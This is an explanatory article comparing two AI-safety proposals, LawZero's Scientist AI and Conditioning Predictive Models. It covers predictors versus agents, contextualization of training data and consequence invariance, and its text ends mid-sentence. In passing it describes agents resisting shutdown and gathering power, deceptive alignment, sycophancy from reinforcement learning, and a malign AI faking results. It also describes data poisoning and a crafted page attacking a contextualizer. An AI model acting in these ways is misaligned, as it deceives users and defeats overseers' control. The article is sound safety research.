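# Scientist AI and conditioned language models: two ways to build an AI that predicts without acting

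## Two ways to get answers from an AI that only predicts

A predictor, such as a weather model, is an AI system that outputs a probability, or a probable continuation of some text, and is never trained to bring anything about. An agent chooses its outputs for the outcomes they lead to, as a chess engine does within the narrow domain of chess. Two research proposals try to get useful work out of very capable AI while keeping it a predictor. Scientist AI, the project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Montreal nonprofit LawZero, aims to build a system that estimates the probability that a statement about the world is true. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues (2023), proposes giving an ordinary language model a text whose most likely continuation is the work of a helpful human author.

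*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates at length an old reason for avoiding agents. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal therefore has reason to resist shutdown and gather power, and nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule this out. A system without goals has no such reason. Much of what people want from AI, such as a forecast, a diagnosis, or a judgment on whether some code is dangerous, is the answer to a question, and answering a question seems to require knowledge but not goals.

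### What makes a system an agent

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, splits agency into three components, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and to reason with it. The more a system has of all three, the more agentic it is. Scientist AI is a bet that a designer can remove most of the danger by limiting affordances and goal-directedness while keeping the intelligence.

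An AI's affordances are hard to cut, because even a machine that only displays numbers affects the world if doctors and ministers act on them. Safety therefore depends mostly on limiting goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues explain what counts as goal-directed with the example of a classifier, a program that assigns cases to classes. To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 candidate drugs work. The usual training score is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to what happened. Under that score, a classifier with no further information does best by giving each drug a 20% chance of working. If the designer counts every working drug twice, the best answer rises to 33%, although the drugs have not changed. On Fornasiere and colleagues' account, only the classifier trained with double counting has a preference.

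A language model starts out like the first classifier. Its developers split a huge corpus of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A network with only this training is called a pretrained language model. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that such a network, as a model of its corpus, has no goal, but developers can easily give it one through further training or through software that keeps setting it tasks. Even without these, the network can write like someone with goals, because people with goals wrote the corpus. Whether that simulated author is itself an agent is a separate dispute.

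### Conditioning and Bayes' rule

Both proposals rest on conditioning, which means fixing some information and asking what is probable given it. The rule for doing so is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 drugs work. Suppose all 100 go through a trial, and 16 of the 20 working drugs pass, along with 8 of the 80 useless ones that pass by luck. Of the 24 drugs that pass, 16 work, so a drug that has passed has a 67% probability of working, up from 20% before the trial.

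Whether a drug works is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly and a forecaster has to infer it from observations such as trial results. People's statements are also observations, but they are often weaker evidence. Suppose every manufacturer publishes a verdict on its own drug, and the verdict is favourable for 18 of the 20 drugs that work and 48 of the 80 that do not. A favourable verdict then raises the probability that a drug works from 20% to only 27% (18 out of 66).

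### One question, put to both

A pretrained language model has no special way of handling a question such as "Will this drug work?" It just continues the text it is given. If that text is the opening of the manufacturer's announcement, a perfect model of such announcements gives a favourable verdict a probability of 66%, because 66 manufacturers in 100 publish one. That is the correct probability that the announcement will be favourable, even though only 20 of the 100 drugs work.

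Hubinger and colleagues accept that the model predicts documents, and they focus on choosing the document. Instead of the manufacturer's announcement, the user might write the heading of an independent review by competent authors, dated after the end of the trial. To continue it well, a good enough model has to infer what state of the world and what kind of author would have produced that heading, then predict what such an author would write next. In one of their examples, the prompt describes a researcher starting a project, and the model predicts what one would observe a year later. That prediction includes the results of the year's work, which is how the approach is supposed to produce new research rather than summaries of what is already on the internet. However, a prompt can specify only what someone wrote or saw, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. The user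 can condition on a report that the drug worked, but not directly on the fact that it worked.

All this assumes that a large language model trained to predict also works internally as a predictor, which nobody has established. Hubinger and colleagues list competing descriptions of such a model, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power, and choose to examine the predictive one.

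The Scientist AI Predictor takes a statement and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. To ask about the drug, the user would have to rephrase the question as a true-or-false statement, such as "this drug shortens the illness by at least two days". If the manufacturer's favourable verdict were the only evidence, the right output on the numbers above would be 0.27.

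The formal version is in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The user supplies a context x and a statement y, and the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior P_n(y | x). That posterior is defined by

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

where P_0 is a prior over which statements, out of a vast set, are true together, and D_n is a dataset of n examples. Two requirements are meant to keep the estimate free of other people's goals and of any of its own. Contextualization rewrites the training text so that "the manufacturer says the drug works" enters the data as a fact about the manufacturer. Consequence invariance bars any training signal that depends on what a prediction brings about.

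A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as a mechanism by which the drug might act. The Predictor evaluates these, and the system can average over several of them to reach a better estimate than it would in one step. (In the March 2026 overview, the Predictor is called the "estimator" and the Explainer the "generator".) Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest", meaning that its answers are calibrated and serve no strategy. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, because thin data or a bad prior can make the posterior itself wrong.

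A conditioned language model can write a whole trial protocol or proof, but the user must then decide how far to believe it. Scientist AI gives the probability that a statement is true, which is already a degree of belief, but a person or program must first propose the statement.

### Why today's assistants are neither

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude began as pretrained language models, which their developers then trained further. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the usual recipe, in which the network first learns to imitate human text and is then rewarded for answers that users approve of, a method called reinforcement learning. When a user asks an assistant whether the drug will work, the reply comes from a network whose training favoured replies that people liked. After the second stage, the reply is therefore neither the most likely next text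 in a document nor an estimate of whether the statement is true.

LawZero traces sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, to this stage. It says that training a model to please makes the model's outputs depend on their effects, which is what distinguishes an agent. The model may acquire goals that nobody specified in the same way, and Bengio and colleagues call the result implicit agency. They think imitating human writing alone is enough to pass on some human drives, and that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse.

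Hubinger and colleagues are less sure that further training stops a model from being a predictor. They point out that developers can use reinforcement learning instead of a prompt to condition a model, when the training includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. They leave open whether prediction is the best description of a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer cannot assume that it still is, so an argument for the safety of a pretrained model does not carry over to an assistant built from it.

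### Where the two proposals come from

The idea of an AI that only answers questions predates powerful language models. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines the "Oracle AI", which "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and finds that even this narrow design is difficult to control. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers working on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI while it is contained, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

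The language models that came next did not fit the older categories. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a model like GPT is neither an agent nor an oracle. Scott Alexander's summary, *Janus' Simulators*, retells a story from the essay. A user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, GPT was completing a text about the question, and nothing in that text called for a clever reply. On this view the model simulates how texts continue, and any character who speaks in them is part of the simulation.

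In a January 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues turned this picture into a plan and listed its hazards. They most stressed the risk that a model might predict the output of another AI, possibly a malign one, without the user knowing. They still judged careful conditioning to be the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models.

Bengio and colleagues made the first full case for Scientist AI in February 2025, without equations. Their design had a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They foresaw three uses: helping human scientists, checking the proposed actions of AI agents, and assisting research on how to build even more capable AI safely. In June 2025, LawZero (2025) announced its founding, with a technical team of more than 15 researchers. The overview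 followed in March 2026 and the formal paper in June, with a revision dated 14 July. The formal paper's main result is an upper bound, under stated assumptions, on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. LawZero says the argument addresses hidden goals in the Predictor and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that someone builds around it.

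### What exists and what is still a plan

The second route is already open in the sense that anyone with access to a pretrained language model can write it a prompt. But Hubinger and colleagues were reasoning about stronger models than those of 2023 and finer control than a prompt gives. For example, they would like to condition on an article actually appearing at the *New York Times* web address, whereas a prompt may only contain the newspaper's name.

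Scientist AI is mostly a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it, and their safety bound is a mathematical result that doesn't require a trained system. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. According to its research page, LawZero is still building the system, and the experiments described there use existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models.

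LawZero's funding has grown faster than the public evidence for its approach. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, July 2026) reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff, had not settled on a final product, and aimed first to attach a guardrail to other companies' models. Two months later, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

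Both approaches involve the same tasks. Someone has to prepare the text, train a network on it and ask the trained model a question. The next step is to check whose words the output represents and whether publishing a forecast would change the outcome. The user then has to use the answer, and researchers have to test whether a real model behaves as argued. LawZero places most of its safeguards in the data and training, while Hubinger and colleagues place most of theirs in the prompt.

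## Preparing the text: recording who said what

Most text on the web comes without reliable information about who wrote it, when, or why. The sentence "The Earth is flat" might come from a believer, a comedian or a teacher describing a common mistake, and a system that learns from such text needs a way to tell these cases apart. Hubinger and colleagues consider labelling the text and leaving some of it out, while LawZero wants to rewrite all of it.

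### The camera

Hubinger and colleagues use the word *camera* for the whole process that turns the world into training data. The word comes from a thought experiment about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In the experiment, an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and covers the lens with a screen showing the diamond still in place, the correct prediction is the same as if nothing had happened. A language model's camera includes the people who write about the world, the program that copies their pages, the filters that discard some of the copies, and the program that cuts the rest into tokens.

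To predict the corpus well, a model has to learn how the text was collected and filtered, as well as what the world is like. Suppose a filter drops every page that contains a swear word. A model trained on the remaining pages should predict football forums with no swearing, even though real ones often contain it.

The corpus does not determine which camera a model learns. If the newest page dates from 2025, the data fit a camera that stopped collecting pages in 2025 just as well as one that will go on collecting them for years. Given a page dated 2030, a model that learned the first kind of camera would treat it as a page written no later than 2025 with a false date, while a model that learned the second kind could treat it as a real page from 2030 and try to forecast its contents.

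### Date and address tags

The smallest change is to mark every training document with its date and web address, so that users can put the same kind of tag in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. Adding a research forum's address and a June date to the prompt makes the joke less likely.

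They suggest putting the tags at random points in each document, with the date and address in random order. A user could then stop after any passage, add the marker that opens a tag, and read the probabilities the model gives to different dates and addresses. These probabilities would show the model's estimate of the passage's source.

A tag is only text, though, and can be wrong. If imitators wrote one in twenty of the pages tagged with a newspaper's address, a well-trained model will allow a 5% chance of imitation whenever it sees that address. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to using genuine tags in training, and to make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible. They think users can still write made-up tags in prompts if the model has learned to predict only its training data. A model that has learned to predict any text resembling that data might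 also consider the possibility that a tag is made up.

Even without tags, pretrained models pick up some information about how reliable a text is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that placed either true or false sentences before a factual statement and measured the probability of the correct final word. That probability was lower after false sentences by a factor of 4.55, which is like a fall from 50% to 11%. Yet a simple classifier reading the internal activity of one of the models, Llama 3 8B, could tell true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. The model seems to contain information about what is true but to use less of it when the surrounding text is unreliable. This is appropriate for predicting documents, and it gives some reason to expect that a model would use a tag, although the test did not measure how much a tag would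 add.

Developers could also train on documents in chronological order, so that each new document is later than everything the model has already seen. But short gaps between documents would only train the model to predict a few minutes ahead, while long gaps would leave it with very few examples. Hubinger and colleagues think short predictions could be chained into longer ones, but they are less confident that a model trained this way would directly predict years ahead.

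### Leaving out AI-written text and recent text

Tags help a user specify a human source, but they do not stop the model from predicting the work of a malign AI, which is the main hazard of the approach. The next option is to delete all AI-written text from the corpus. The model would still learn that AI exists from human writing about it, but it would never have to predict an AI's output during training. With luck, it would learn a camera that records only human writing.

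Filtering out AI text can go wrong even if the developers are careful. If a few AI-written pages slip through, they contradict the rule "AI text never appears", and the model may instead learn that AI text appears rarely. Even with a perfect filter, the data would also fit the rule "the filter catches today's AI text", which doesn't rule out text from a better AI. Hubinger and colleagues raise a third objection, which they think may be fatal. A malign superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants, and the filter would correctly classify the result as human writing.

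Training only on older text makes a hidden AI author less likely, without any need to detect AI-written text. Suppose a user asks for a breakthrough that human researchers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing. If the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a malign AI already existing in secret, and such an AI would certainly fake the breakthrough, the AI is ten times as likely as the humans to be the author. If the training text ends early enough for the chance of a hidden AI to be 1 in a million, the humans are 100 times as likely as the AI to be the author.

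The drawback is that the model has less information and can answer fewer questions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce this drawback by building a large, rich dataset now for use in later years. A simpler approach is to train on all the data and then write prompts about the past. But if a prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020 and the training data runs to 2022, the data will contain plenty of evidence that no such war happened. The model may then treat the prompt as fiction, or as a sign that something has tampered with the record. Deleting the contradictory evidence before training might help, unless the model learns to predict the deletions.

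### Contextualization

LawZero's method, contextualization, rewrites the corpus to record which source made each statement and when, without deleting anything. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that such a record is true even if the statement is false. For example, the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but Ptolemy did write that it does. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, used the earlier name "truthification" for the same process.

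The contextualizer, the program that rewrites the raw text, first turns it into statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so the contextualizer adds a speaker: "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". It then puts each statement into one of two formats. *Factual syntax* is for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven results. Everything else, including any doubtful case, becomes a *communication act*, a record that a source said something, with the source, place and date attached and a note of whether the source was making a claim.

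The table shows how four of LawZero's examples would come out. The source of the climate claim is invented.

| Original text | Training record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F" | Factual syntax: the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F | Nothing |
| "Global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035" | Communication act: a climate institute made this claim in its 2025 report | Whether temperatures will rise that much |
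| "Hello!" | Communication act: Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Nothing, because a greeting makes no claim |
| "Red is the best color" | Communication act: Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" | Whether he really prefers red |

A source tag would only add an address and a date to each of these four texts. For the last three, the tag and the communication act hold much the same information. But Scientist AI can also write the climate claim in factual syntax, with no speaker, as a latent variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. Factual syntax therefore marks something as observed when it appears in the training data, but elsewhere it states a hypothesis that may be false.

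A contextualizer could easily go too far with the remark about the color red. Bengio and colleagues mention "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" as another way to turn the remark into a proper statement. That version is true or false, but it is an inference about his mind, and he may have been joking. Only the version that reports his words is safe to record as an observation. Recording what people said also lets the contextualizer avoid moral disputes. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true at all, but they can still agree that a given person said it.

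### An internet full of flat-earth claims

Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Suppose 90% of the pages containing "The Earth is" then continue with "flat". A pretrained language model that sees only those three words should give "flat" a probability of about 90%. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, every extra copy makes the error worse and harder to fix after training.

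Tags would solve part of the problem. If the flat-Earth text had not reached the geophysics journals, a prompt with a journal's address would still produce text that describes the Earth as round. This works as long as a clean source exists and the user knows which one it is.

In a contextualized dataset, each copy of a claim becomes a record that a certain source made it on a certain date. Fornasiere and colleagues say these records improve the model's picture of the people who believe in a flat Earth "without necessarily affecting" its own estimate of whether the Earth is flat. The records can still change that estimate, because under Bayes' rule a claim is evidence. Suppose a person is twice as likely to post that the Earth is flat if it is. Twenty independent posts would then multiply the odds of a flat Earth by about a million (2 to the power of 20). If a single campaign wrote all twenty,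 they would count as roughly one post and double the odds.

Contextualization preserves the names and dates that would help the Predictor recognize a campaign, and it keeps the claims separate from measurements that a flat Earth could not explain. It does not by itself stop the flood from misleading the Predictor. The user can ask about "The Earth is flat" in factual syntax without naming a trusted source, but it is a separate question whether the answer would be about the world or about what people write.

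### Who decides what counts as an observation?

LawZero's own examples do not fit its rule very well. It lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and Bengio and colleagues do the same with "The Earth orbits the Sun". Both are well-established conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements, not direct measurements, program outputs or proofs. In his talk, Bengio classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, which would seem to include the research on smoking. Bengio and colleagues also allow the contextualizer's designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning. In practice, then, the designers decide which statements count as factual, and they need a list of exceptions or a stricter rule.

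Even the temperature in Zagreb is an indirect observation. Instruments took readings, someone averaged them, and a weather service published the result. A strict contextualizer would record that the weather service reported 55.9°F. If it treated every measurement this way, it would have almost no factual observations left.

These choices matter because of how the formal theory uses the data. Bengio and colleagues treat the dataset D_n as a list of statements x_1 to x_n, and the posterior conditions on this event:

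for every i from 1 to n, the collection process selected x_i, and x_i is true

Any statement in the list therefore has a posterior probability of 100%, and no other record can lower it. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's praise raised the probability that its drug works to only 27%. If the contextualizer mistakenly writes "the drug works" in factual syntax, that probability becomes 100%. The opposite mistake, recording a sound measurement as a communication act, only weakens the evidence. This difference is a good reason to make communication acts the default.

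Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will happen, and they propose checking data quality and making the Predictor's answers more cautious. The checks will have to catch most of the errors, because a false statement in factual syntax makes the Predictor more confident, so its uncertainty won't reveal the mistake.

### False sources and selected records

A forged source can get past both methods. When an audience member asked Bengio about poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad training data, he replied that developers must secure the pipeline and check that text came from the page it is attributed to. That check would catch text attributed to the wrong page, but not a false author's name on a genuine page. It would be safer to record only which website displayed the text and when, and to leave the author to be inferred. Bengio described the records roughly this way in his talk,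 but the formal definition requires a named agent.

Contextualization weakens simple poisoning. A planted page counts only as evidence that someone wrote it, and the claim being true is only one possible explanation for why they did. Bengio and colleagues call this protection partial and do not rule out attacks on the contextualizer itself. For example, if the contextualizer is a language model, an attacker could write a page designed to make it label a false claim as a proven theorem. If it worked, that one page could do more damage than thousands of ordinary false pages.

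An attacker can also mislead the Predictor with records that are all true. In the earlier drug example, 80% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones pass a trial. Suppose a company runs ten independent trials of a useless drug, one succeeds, and only that result reaches the dataset. If the Predictor treats it as the only trial, the probability that the drug works rises from 20% to 67%. All ten results together would have lowered it to about 3 in a million.

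Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the data to steer the Predictor. They think this would be difficult to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave it outside their analysis. But milder selection can happen without an attacker, because researchers often leave failed trials unpublished. Their formula partly addresses this by including the fact that the collection process selected each record. A Predictor could in principle learn from this that failed trials tend to be missing, much as a language model learns about its camera.

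### The cost of rewriting a corpus

Nobody can yet estimate the cost of the whole process, because contextualization still lacks a finished algorithm. Small models can already handle something close to the first step. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to split sentences into separate claims. The model also rewrote passages so that they made sense without the preceding text, for example by replacing pronouns with names. The prompts needed only a few worked examples. Deciding whether a claim is a measurement or hearsay is harder, and the model was not prompted to do it.

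The computation needed to prepare the text depends on the size of the model that does the sorting. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model reads a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and writes out a new version of the same length. As a rough estimate, this would take about 7% of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on that corpus. If the sorting is hard enough to need a 70-billion-parameter model, the share rises to two-thirds. The names, places and dates in each record would require more computation still, because they make the new corpus longer.

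## Training a predictor that gains nothing from the outcome

To train a network, developers choose a score, called the loss, and adjust the network to lower it. The loss determines what a perfectly trained network would output, but not how the network arrives at its outputs or what it does with inputs unlike those in training. Both proposals therefore also need an argument about what kind of network the training is likely to produce.

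### The two training targets

For each token, a language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. In the drug example, a model that gives a favourable verdict a probability of 66%, the share of manufacturers that publish one, has an average loss of 0.64. A model that gives it 20%, the share of drugs that work, has an average loss of 1.14. Training therefore pushes the model towards 66%, the figure that describes what manufacturers write.

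The difference of 0.50 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true frequencies p and the second model's probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

The Scientist AI Predictor has a different target, P_n, the posterior probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues require a loss J with J(P_n) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q, but do not commit to a particular formula.

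Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor by penalizing inconsistencies, because nobody can compute P_n exactly for a large dataset and compare the Predictor's answers with it. When a record shows a manufacturer praising its drug, the Explainer must include "the drug works" among the possible explanations. Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 20%, and puts the probability of praise at 90% if the drug works and 60% if it is useless. These figures imply that manufacturers will praise 66% of drugs, which matches the data. If the 20% rose to 50% and nothing else changed, the implied figure would be 75% and the loss would increase.

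But 50%, 80% and 52% also imply 66%. The Predictor cannot determine how many drugs work from the verdicts alone, so it has to use the trial results and the prior.

### Why prediction may be the easiest objective to instil

Very different kinds of network can reach a low loss. One might predict well because predicting is all it does. Another might be an agent with some other goal that predicts well during training so that training doesn't change its goal, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a network whose internal aim matches its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is the easiest version of this problem they know of.

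*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists nine descriptions of what a language model might be and discards four that are unlikely to hold for very capable models. For example, an agent that cared only about correct grammar would eventually predict worse than one that cared about prediction.

| Candidate | What it keeps track of | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with a fixed camera | What certain physical sources, such as a set of websites, will show | Gives the likeliest next observation |
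| General inductor | Every process that could have produced its data | Combines their predictions, weighted by Bayes' rule |
| Loss-minimizing agent | What the training set contains | Picks the output with the lowest loss |
| Long-run accuracy agent | Prompts and correct continuations over a long period | May predict badly now to make later text easier to predict |
| Deceptive agent | Its own goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Picks whatever serves that goal |

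Hubinger and colleagues prefer the predictor with a fixed camera because they worry that a general inductor might conclude that its data comes from a simulation.

All five candidates need a good model of the world, so the argument depends on how much extra information it takes to specify each one's aim. As an invented example, suppose each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a candidate, and that "satisfy human preferences" takes 1,000 bits to specify, prediction takes 25, and the simplest goal for a deceptive agent takes 20. Training for human preferences would then favour the deceptive agent by a factor of 2 to the power of 980, while training for prediction would favour it by a factor of only 32. Hubinger and colleagues claim that the gap is small for prediction, but either candidate could still be the simpler one.

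A simple objective also helps if the order of learning matters. A network may learn a crude goal before it learns the real objective, and later learn to act as if it had the real objective while keeping the crude goal. A simple objective leaves less time for this to happen.

The predictor also has to specify its camera, including how the camera behaves in situations not seen in training. A deceptive agent can avoid storing some of that information by working out at run time which predictions serve its goal, although it needs something like a camera of its own to tell whether the goal is being met. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend making data collection as simple as possible. By this argument, contextualization has a drawback, because a camera that separates measurements from claims is more complicated than one that copies web pages.

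Pretraining scores each token separately, so it does not directly reward plans that bring benefits later, and a network can do well for a long time without representing its own situation. But predicting people means modelling their plans, and further training could turn the same mechanisms into an agent. Even a system that aims only to predict might search internally for programs that help it do so, then run a harmful one. Unlike with an aligned agent, the harm would give it no reason to avoid this.

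No one has measured the description lengths that the argument depends on. Hubinger and colleagues want tools for inspecting a network's internals to confirm that it is a predictor.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

In reinforcement learning, a person or program gives each output x a reward r(x). With a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

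Here p₀ is the pretrained model, p is the fine-tuned model and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues gave the distribution that maximizes this score:

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(p ‖ p*). The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence.

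Suppose a pretrained model writes proofs, and 10% of them are correct. A checker gives each correct proof a 0.9 probability of being correct and each wrong one 0.1. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 1, correct proofs get a total weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and wrong ones get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Half of the fine-tuned model's proofs would then be correct, as if the user had conditioned on the checker accepting the proof. Hubinger and colleagues recommend basing rewards on the logarithm of a probability for this reason. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that exp(r) is a probability only if the reward r is never positive. If a reward has an upper limit, developers can meet this condition by subtracting a constant, which cancels out in Z.

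If β is 0.5, the formula squares the checker's probabilities, which in effect counts them twice, and the share of correct proofs rises to 90%. This resembles the double counting that, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, gave a classifier a preference. A weak penalty can therefore push a model beyond what the evidence supports, even if training reaches p* exactly.

The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model agrees with a user's mistake in 1% of its replies and corrects it in the other 99%, and human raters give agreement one extra point of reward. After training, the model agrees 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.25, 60% at β = 0.2 and more than 99% at β = 0.1. A rare reply overtakes a common one when its extra reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio between the common reply's original probability and the rare one's. *On Distinguishing Capability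 Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that behaviour can seem to change suddenly as the reward gap or β crosses a threshold.

### When fine-tuning stops being conditioning

Without a penalty, nothing keeps the model close to the original model p₀. If every output with a cat in it gets a reward of 1 and every other output gets 0, a model that always produces the same cat picture scores as well as one that produces all the cat pictures the original would make. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that the penalty breaks this tie by selecting p*. In this example, as β shrinks towards zero, p* approaches the original model conditioned on there being a cat.

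Real training may not get close to p*. Models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often show mode collapse, settling on a narrow set of outputs where the formula would predict more variety. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may differ from p* in other ways too. They do not think an explicit penalty is essential, citing experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a penalty gave no more true reward than stopping training early at the same KL divergence. Both methods keep the model near its starting point, but the proof covers only the explicit penalty.

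Even if fine-tuning conditions the model, developers may not know what the condition is. A reward for helpfulness could lead the model to predict a helpful AI, or an AI pretending to be helpful. The two could earn the same reward in training but behave differently later.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula describes outputs, while safety depends on what produces them. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* for the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leaves a predictor in place and merely conditions it. They consider this plausible but uncertain. Training might start with a predictor of a helpful character, strip away everything except the character's planning, and end up with an agent. It might also favour an agent because a fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights, whereas a prompted model gets it from the prompt.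 Mixing in more pretraining or using a KL penalty would help by forcing the network to keep its general ability to predict.

### Consequence invariance

Bengio and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by ruling out the kind of reward that causes it. Under their rule, consequence invariance, developers may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what releasing its answers did, would do or ought to do. It covers the loss, the procedure for updating the network and the choice of which saved version of the network, or checkpoint, to use. The table applies the rule to some common practices.

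| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Choose a checkpoint by its loss on fixed data | Yes |
| Choose a checkpoint by its errors after deployment | No |
| Reward answers that users approve of | No |
| Penalize a Predictor because its answers would cause harm | No |
| Train the Predictor to forecast the effects of releasing an answer | Yes |
| Record observed effects in the dataset for a later training run | Yes |
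| Withhold a harmful answer at release, using separate code | Yes |

The rule even forbids training the Predictor to prevent harm, because a Predictor that adjusted its answers to bring about good outcomes would still be choosing them for their effects. LawZero therefore leaves harm prevention to the guardrail, which is outside the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. A *consequence shuffle* σ swaps possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. It might, for example, exchange heads and tails on every future toss of a fair coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers are unaffected when σ is applied to both the context and the statement:

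Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

They illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the movement, and if it gives a chance between 25% and 75% of a move up, that becomes the actual chance. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast a probable move up whenever the number was below 10 and a probable move down whenever it was above. Swapping up and down gives a mirror image of the same world, so an invariant Predictor that pushes the number towards 10 from one position must push it equally strongly towards −10 from the mirrored position. It therefore cannot steer the number to 10 from every position, but it could still steer it to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

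The exact posterior P_n satisfies the definition, but a network in the middle of training almost certainly will not. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to training itself, so that shuffling a Predictor and then updating it must give the same probabilities as updating it and then shuffling it. They admit that this is strong and hard to check from the outside. How it relates to the plain-language rule is still partly an open question.

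A business could find the plain-language rule hard to follow. If LawZero scrapped a version of the Predictor because customers complained about the results of its advice, LawZero would be selecting Predictors by their consequences, even if no complaint entered the training data.

### A bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

Even without a harmful incentive, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, because it has random elements. Bengio and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance of this.

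Developers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor behind its guardrail counts as dangerous if it raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. If A_safe is the logarithm of 2, for example, a dangerous Predictor more than doubles the odds of H. The probabilities of H come from the posterior P_n, so the bound does not cover hazards that the data and prior fail to reveal.

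The next step is to sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss. The bound uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization, when the network's weights are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction, in any band and at any step.

Within every band, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives

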